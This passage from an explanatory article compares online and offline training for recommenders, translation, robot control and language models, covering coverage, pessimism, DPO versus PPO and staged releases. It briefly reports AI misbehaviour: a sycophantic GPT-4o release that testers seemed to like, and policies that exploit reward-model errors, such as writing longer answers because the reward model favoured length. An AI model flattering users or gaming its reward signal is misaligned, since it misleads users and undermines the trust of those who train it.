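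Instability is harder to quantify than memory use. In PPO, the value model learns at the same time as the policy, and its mistakes can make a mediocre answer look better than expected. The policy also generates its own training data, so if an update makes its answers worse, the next batch contains worse answers, whereas a bad update in DPO doesn't change the dataset. PPO's limit on the size of each change and the KL penalty are both partly meant to keep the answers from getting steadily worse.

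But training on recorded outputs doesn't guarantee stability either, as Meta found with DPO and Kuaishou with dislikes. Developers can make training more stable without giving up fresh outputs by taking smaller steps, dropping the value model or generating new answers less often.

### Staying partly online

Most of these remedies remove one kind of online learning and keep another.

| Remedy | Fresh outputs | Fresh human feedback | Learning from live use |
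|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model in place of raters | Yes | Only when people judge a new batch | No |
| Small share of randomised traffic | Yes | Yes, from the users who see it | At once, as at YouTube, or later from the log |
| Staged releases | A new set from each version | Yes, on each version | In repeated rounds |
| Human supervision | Yes | Yes, as corrections | Possible, but developers usually train after the drive |

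Staged releases and human supervision both let a developer learn from real use while limiting the damage. In a staged release, a small group tries each new version before everyone else gets it. This would not have stopped people from abusing Tay, but fewer people would have seen the result. Staged releases are less good at catching slow or subtle harm, as OpenAI found when its test group seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Supervision suits cars because somebody is already in the driver's seat. Nobody can watch every conversation with a chatbot, but people could check a sample of the feedback before the developer trains on it.

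Simulators avoid any harm to users, and researchers now propose them for testing as well as training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* that live A/B tests use a lot of computing resources, annoy users and take a long time, though they cite these drawbacks as motivation and do not measure them. They propose using a language model to simulate a film viewer. The model has a profile based on a real person's ratings, takes posters and descriptions as input, keeps a record of what it has seen and selects what to click. Each action uses some of a fixed supply of simulated energy, and dull pages use more, so the simulated viewer eventually leaves.

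The researchers tested five recommenders, from random choice to a neural network called DeepFM, with three different language models simulating the viewers. The recommenders ranked in the same order by click rate with all three models, with random choice last and DeepFM first. But the click rates varied widely between models. For random recommendations, the rate was 8.7% with GPT-4o-mini, 23.3% with GPT-4o and 29.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers could probably use a simulator like this to reject a terrible recommender before any real person has to use it. Choosing between two good ones is much harder, because a difference of a tenth of a percent may matter to a large platform.

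## What offline learning loses

Training on a record avoids the drawbacks of exploration and the wait for raters, but it provides no way to test the policy's reward estimates by trying new choices. A record contains many results for the choices that the logging policy made often, and few or none for the rest. Training favors the choices with the highest estimated reward, and some of those estimates will be too high because they are based on very little data.

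Suppose a log contains a popular video that people saw 10,000 times and clicked on 10% of the time, and 100 obscure videos that people saw ten times each. Every obscure video has a true click rate of 5%. There is about a 69% chance that at least one of them got three or more clicks, which puts its estimated rate at 30% or higher. A policy that maximises estimated clicks would show this lucky video to everyone, and the click rate would fall from 10% to 5%. Online learning would make the mistake obvious after a few hundred more views, but offline learning can't correct it until somebody collects new data.

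Language models have far more opportunities to make such mistakes. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens could write 30,000<sup>100</sup> different outputs of 100 tokens, a number with 448 digits. The system has to estimate the value of nearly all of them from the few that people have judged.

### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage is how well a record represents the choices that a good policy would make. Chi and colleagues measure it with a ratio:

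$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)}$$

*d*\* is how often the best policy would be in situation *s* and choose *a*, and *d*<sub>log</sub> is how often the same combination appears in the record. *C*\* is the largest ratio of *d*\* to *d*<sub>log</sub> across all combinations. If a combination would occur 20% of the time under the best policy but makes up only 2% of the record, its ratio is 10. *C*\* is 1 if the best policy produced the record, and infinite if the record leaves out something the best policy would do.

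The amount of data needed to get close to the best policy grows in proportion to *C*\*. A record with a *C*\* of 10 therefore has to be about ten times as long as one that the best policy produced, and Chi and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the record only has to cover what the best policy does, as long as training avoids the gaps elsewhere.

Pessimism does this by lowering the score of a choice when its estimated reward is uncertain. For a single recommendation, a simple version is

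$$\text{score}=\max\left(\hat r-\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\;0\right)$$

where *r̂* is the estimated reward, *n* is the number of times the choice appears in the record and *c* sets the degree of caution. With *c* at 1, the popular video scores 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.09. The lucky video's penalty is 0.32, more than its estimated click rate of 0.30, so it scores 0 and the policy leaves it alone.

This is the reverse of the bonus that Pinterest gives to new pictures. An uncertain choice is worth trying in online learning because the result will improve the next estimate, but offline learning has no next estimate to improve, so uncertainty is only a risk.

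For sequences of choices, Chi and colleagues subtract a penalty at every step:

$$Q(s,a)=\max\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat{\mathbb E}[V(s')]-b(s,a),\;0\big\}$$

The middle term is the estimated value of the next situation. The penalty *b* shrinks as the record contains more examples of what follows this choice. Without the penalty, one overestimated situation would inflate the value of every earlier choice that leads to it.

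Pessimism also makes a policy miss good options. A video with a true click rate of 20% scores 0 after two clicks in ten views, the same as the lucky video. After 100 views at the same rate, it would score 0.10 and beat the popular video, but offline learning cannot collect the extra views.

### When the record contains only the top answer

Coverage is worst when a product always shows its top-ranked output. Commercial translation systems usually do this to avoid showing users inferior translations. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, 2017) calls the standard methods for correcting a log "theoretically questionable" in this setting.

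Importance weighting divides the new policy's probability of an output by the old policy's. If the old system always gave the same translation of a sentence, the old probability was 1 for that translation and 0 for every other. Dividing by 1 corrects nothing, and the other translations never appear in the log. That leaves this objective to maximise:

$$J=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$$

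where *δ*<sub>t</sub> is the reward that a user gave to translation *y*<sub>t</sub> of sentence *x*<sub>t</sub>. Suppose a log has three sentences, whose translations earned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. *J* is highest, at 0.53, when the policy repeats all three translations with certainty, including the terrible one. Any positive reward makes an output more likely, so the policy mostly learns to copy the old system.

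Self-normalisation divides the sum of probability-weighted rewards by the sum of the probabilities:

$$J_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_t\delta_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_t\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

If the policy repeats all three translations, this is still 0.53. If it drops the terrible one, the result rises to 1.5/2, or 0.75, so training now discourages bad translations. But dropping the decent one as well raises it to 0.9. A policy can therefore do well on this objective by repeating only the best translations in the log, without learning what to write in place of the others.

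Another fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. In the example the average is 0.53, so the rewards become 0.37, 0.07 and −0.43, and training makes the terrible translation less likely. But if the average is taken over the whole log, training can penalize a reasonable attempt at a difficult sentence as if it were a bad translation.

The most ambitious fix is to train a reward estimator, *δ̂*, on the log and use it to score translations that nobody saw:

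$$J_{\text{est}}=\frac1T\sum_t\Big[\big(\delta_t-\hat\delta(x_t,y_t)\big)\pi(y_t\mid x_t)+\sum_y\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi(y\mid x_t)\Big]$$

This is the doubly robust idea that VK's researchers used for music. Suppose the estimator predicted a reward of 0.3 for the terrible translation and predicts 0.7 for an unseen alternative. The first term corrects the estimate for the logged translation from 0.3 to the 0.1 it received, and the second gives the alternative 0.7. The policy therefore gains by switching to the alternative if the 0.7 estimate is right, which cannot be checked against the log.

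Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested these ideas on two older translation systems, adapting one to TED talks and the other to news. They simulated user ratings with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation. They also made a version of the log in which the old system sampled its translations at random instead of always giving the one it ranked highest. The table shows the gains in BLEU points.

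| Training | TED talks, top translation only | TED talks, sampled translations | News, top translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalisation | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| With a reward estimator | +1.41 | +2.04 | +1.05 |
| With the estimator's influence tuned | +2.02 | +2.09 | +1.13 |
| Training on human translations | +2.82 | +2.82 | +2.81 |

With the best method, a log without randomness was almost as useful for TED talks as one with it. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of sentences provided some exploration. The old system might translate the same word differently in two sentences, so the ratings can show which choice works better even though each sentence has only one translation. The reward estimator was crude, typically missing a sentence's score by 15 points on TED talks, but its errors nearly cancelled out on average. The ratings were simulated, however, and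 real users would probably have provided less useful feedback because moods and misunderstandings affect their ratings.

A later experiment used real people. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked on a system that turns questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public geographical database. Users can seldom check the final answer. Checking the number of hotels in Paris, for example, would mean counting the 951 listed in the database. So the researchers converted each query into short statements, such as the town and the kind of place it searched for, and asked users to mark each as right or wrong. Marking the statements took an average of 16.4 seconds per question.

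Nine people judged 995 queries. Another 22,765 queries received simulated feedback, based on a comparison with known correct queries. The original system had an F1 score of 57.45, which combines the share of all questions it answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Training on the log | Gain with human feedback | Gain with simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate only the fully correct queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
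| Naive objective | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Self-normalisation | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Separate feedback for each part | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Separate feedback and self-normalisation | +0.99 | +6.96 |

Self-normalisation alone made no difference with human feedback, but it helped when combined with separate feedback for each part of the query. That feedback let the system learn from queries that were only partly right. When asked for the closest florist in Manchester, the original system searched for land used for retail, while the improved one searched for florists. The gain from human feedback was statistically significant but small. The simulated log was about 23 times as large and had no human errors, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these differences mattered more.

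### Learning a reward from recorded behaviour

People can also judge old recordings made without feedback. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show people pairs of short clips from such recordings and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, use the model to score all the recordings, and train a policy offline on those scores. The policy doesn't have to run in a simulator or on a road until training is over.

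To save people's time, the method asks them to compare only the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree most. If a share *p* of the models prefers the first clip, the disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the models are evenly split and 0.09 when nine out of ten agree, so the method would choose the evenly split pair.

In a small simulated maze, 15 comparisons selected by the method reached 93.5% of the performance that the true reward gave, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. Randomly selected comparisons reached 78.2%. In a larger maze, the figures were 86.4% and 71.6%. But in a simulation of merging traffic, random comparisons did better than those the method selected. A script with access to the true reward answered the comparisons in these tests, so the results show how well the method works with a perfectly consistent judge.

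The policies could also learn behaviour that nobody had recorded. In one dataset, a simulated robot only travelled between random points in an open space. After one of the researchers compared clips from this data, the trained policy circled the space anticlockwise, although no clip contained a full circle. Another test used data from a cart that moved at random with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright for an average of 23 of every 200 steps in the data and 111 after training.

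These results are consistent with the need for coverage. The recordings contained all the short movements that a circle requires, and training joined them together. Recordings of motorway driving would not contain the movements needed for a three-point turn, however many comparisons people made.

In a pilot study, all six participants successfully used their own comparisons to teach the robot to circle. In the larger maze, people's comparisons led to a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Each person answered 100 questions, which is reasonable for teaching one behaviour but a lot to ask of every passenger in a self-driving car.

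Shin and colleagues also found a flaw in the tests used for offline learning. On many of them, a policy did just as well when they replaced every reward with the same number. With recordings of an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot, the constant reward gave a slightly higher score than the true one, 617 to 572. When a record contains only good behaviour, a method can score well by copying it, so a high score on such a test is no evidence that the method has learned what people want.

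### Supervising an offline policy after release

Offline tests cannot fully show how a policy will behave once it chooses its own actions. *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes having a person supervise the policy after release. Its score is then the task reward minus a penalty for each action the supervisor disagrees with.

One version of the proposal starts with several policies trained offline. It repeatedly deploys the one with the highest value of

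$$\text{average score so far}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of times that policy has run. The bonus ensures that each candidate gets a fair trial. This is exploration, but among whole policies that have already learned the task, so it avoids the random actions that make exploration dangerous.

The researchers trained five policies with different degrees of pessimism for each of three simulated robots and a set of traffic lights. The selection method came close to the best candidate within about 100 trials. The usual shortcut, choosing the policy with the highest reward by its own estimate, sometimes worked badly. For a two-legged walking robot, the shortcut's choice scored 0.23, compared with 0.70 for the selection method's. For a running robot, the shortcut's choice earned slightly more reward from the task, but the supervisor disagreed with 554 of 1,000 actions, compared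 with 72 for the selection method's choice.

The other version trains a single policy further on the supervisor's corrections. It records only moments of strong disagreement, when the supervisor overrides the policy, and trains the policy to do what the supervisor did. In a traffic-light simulation based on data from Hangzhou, this reduced disagreements from 457 to 147 and slightly improved traffic flow.

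The supervisor in all these experiments was another trained policy, not a person. Like the studies in which a program took over from the car, they show what prompt, consistent corrections can add to a policy, but they don't show what corrections from ordinary users would add.

### Online and offline training of language models

Researchers have directly compared online and offline training for language models. In these studies, "online" nearly always refers to fresh outputs, not fresh human labels. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO could use directly, so it is not obvious why online training should do better.

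*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* illustrates one problem with DPO using a policy that has three possible answers. The reference model never gives the third, and people prefer the first to the second. DPO can reach its lowest possible loss with a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. Its loss compares only the first two answers, so once the second has a probability of 0, any nonzero probability for the first gives the same loss. PPO would avoid this because the KL penalty for giving an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the effect is less extreme in practice.

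Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their models were small for 2024, with 770 million parameters. They used a larger model in place of human raters and the same loss for online and offline training. On all four datasets, the online policies had higher peak performance and did better at a given distance from the starting model. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse with further training because they exploited errors in their training signal.

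To test whether poor coverage explained the gap, the researchers saved every answer pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy had the same data as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Using pairs written by a finished online policy, whose answers were much better, didn't close the gap either. Offline training improved when the pairs resembled what the starting policy would write.

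The timing of the data evidently matters as well as its content. An online pair compares answers the policy is currently likely to write, so it can correct a fault the policy still has. After shuffling, the policy may train on the same pair after it has stopped writing such answers or before it has started. A little shuffling did no harm, though, which suggests the data can be slightly out of date.

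Tang and colleagues also found that learning to choose between recorded answers differs from learning to write answers. The offline policies correctly picked the better answer in recorded pairs 60% to 70% of the time, and the online policies did so less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but Lanchantin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They varied how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that wrote answers. In the table, the Math500 column shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard columns show scores on open-ended requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

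| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

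Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics and about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so generating new answers during training mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. For open-ended requests, updating it every 100 steps made training unstable. Updating it every five steps closed most of the gap between offline and online training, and updating it every ten steps did too, except on ArenaHard.

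The offline version's answers all came from the starting model, an advantage that many real datasets lack. The large gains on open-ended requests may be partly due to length, because the reward model favoured long answers and the policies learned to write them. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and the researchers considered length when choosing which version to test, but this may not have removed the effect entirely. Online training on open-ended requests alone also reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, but training on both kinds of task avoided this loss.

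Studies from 2026 mostly agree that fresh outputs help, but disagree about how fresh they must be and when they matter. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer programs and measured how well they picked the best of several. With 1.5 billion parameters, online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.27 points, and DPO did worse than chance. With 14 billion parameters, the gap was 6.65 points. Tang and colleagues had found no sign that larger models would solve the problem, but their models were much smaller. *Aletheia* changed the algorithm as well as the data, so fresh outputs may not account for the whole gap.

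The outputs do not have to come from the latest version of the model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) trained reasoning models on answers written by older copies of themselves. Its method uses no importance weights, and a KL penalty keeps the new model close to the copy that wrote the answers. Training was stable and effective. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) explains that even nominally online systems usually have a slight mismatch of this kind, because they generate answers with a faster approximation of the model being trained.

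New outputs from the model being trained can help even when nothing judges them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) took a method that learns from fixed preference pairs and used unjudged answers from the current model to set the size of each training step. ArenaHard scores rose by 0.5 to 5.6 points on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. This supports the idea that offline training does worse partly because it doesn't account for how the model's outputs change during training.

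*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a different cause for the gap between offline and online training when a student model learns by copying a stronger one. The gap appears only when the student cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, because otherwise offline imitation already matches the expert and online training adds nothing. A small model, for example, might be unable to follow an expert's shortcut through a proof and would learn more from feedback on a longer route it can manage. This explanation fits the smaller gap for larger models in *Aletheia*, though that study did not test it.

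Online training sometimes does worse than offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter European model's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of its starting value. *CroCo* attributes this to online training continuing to optimise against the reward model's mistakes, whereas offline training used the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. Ren and colleagues used their scorer of driving paths only once for much the same reason. The difference in *CroCo* is small and comes from one model and one language, but it illustrates that the value of fresh outputs depends on how well they are judged.

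### Why repeated rounds help, and where they fall short

Repeated rounds of feedback replace the old record with one that covers what the latest policy does. Suppose the policy from the first example goes live and shows its lucky video 1,000 times. If 5% of viewers click, the video's estimated click rate falls from 30% to about 5%, and the next version drops it. Similarly, raters in the next round would see the strange third answer that the other policy gave 90% of the time, and could mark it as worse.

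Repeated rounds of data collection and retraining correct overestimates, because the policy acts on them and the results enter the next round's data, but underestimates can last indefinitely. A video with a true click rate of 20% has about an 11% chance of getting no clicks in its first ten views. If the policy then stops showing it, later rounds will contain no evidence that people like it. Recommenders therefore need some deliberate exploration even if they retrain every day.

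Language models have the same limitation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, explains that fresh preference data can expose faults that don't show up in a fixed dataset, but that training is still limited by what the model produces. If a model never attempts a certain kind of proof, comparing its answers can't teach it to. Someone has to supply an example, as Meta's raters did when they edited Llama 3's answers. Repeated training can make this worse by narrowing the range of answers. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the models' word choices became much more predictable during both online and periodically updated training.

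Tang and colleagues found that their stand-in for human preferences became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the answers the stand-in had learned from. Generating new answers for the same reward model to score cannot repair this, but collecting new human labels in further rounds, as Anthropic did, can.

Each round also has to finish before anyone can learn from it. Users live with a mistake until the next release, and for a car that may be too late. More rounds also cannot show what a car would have done if the driver had not taken over.
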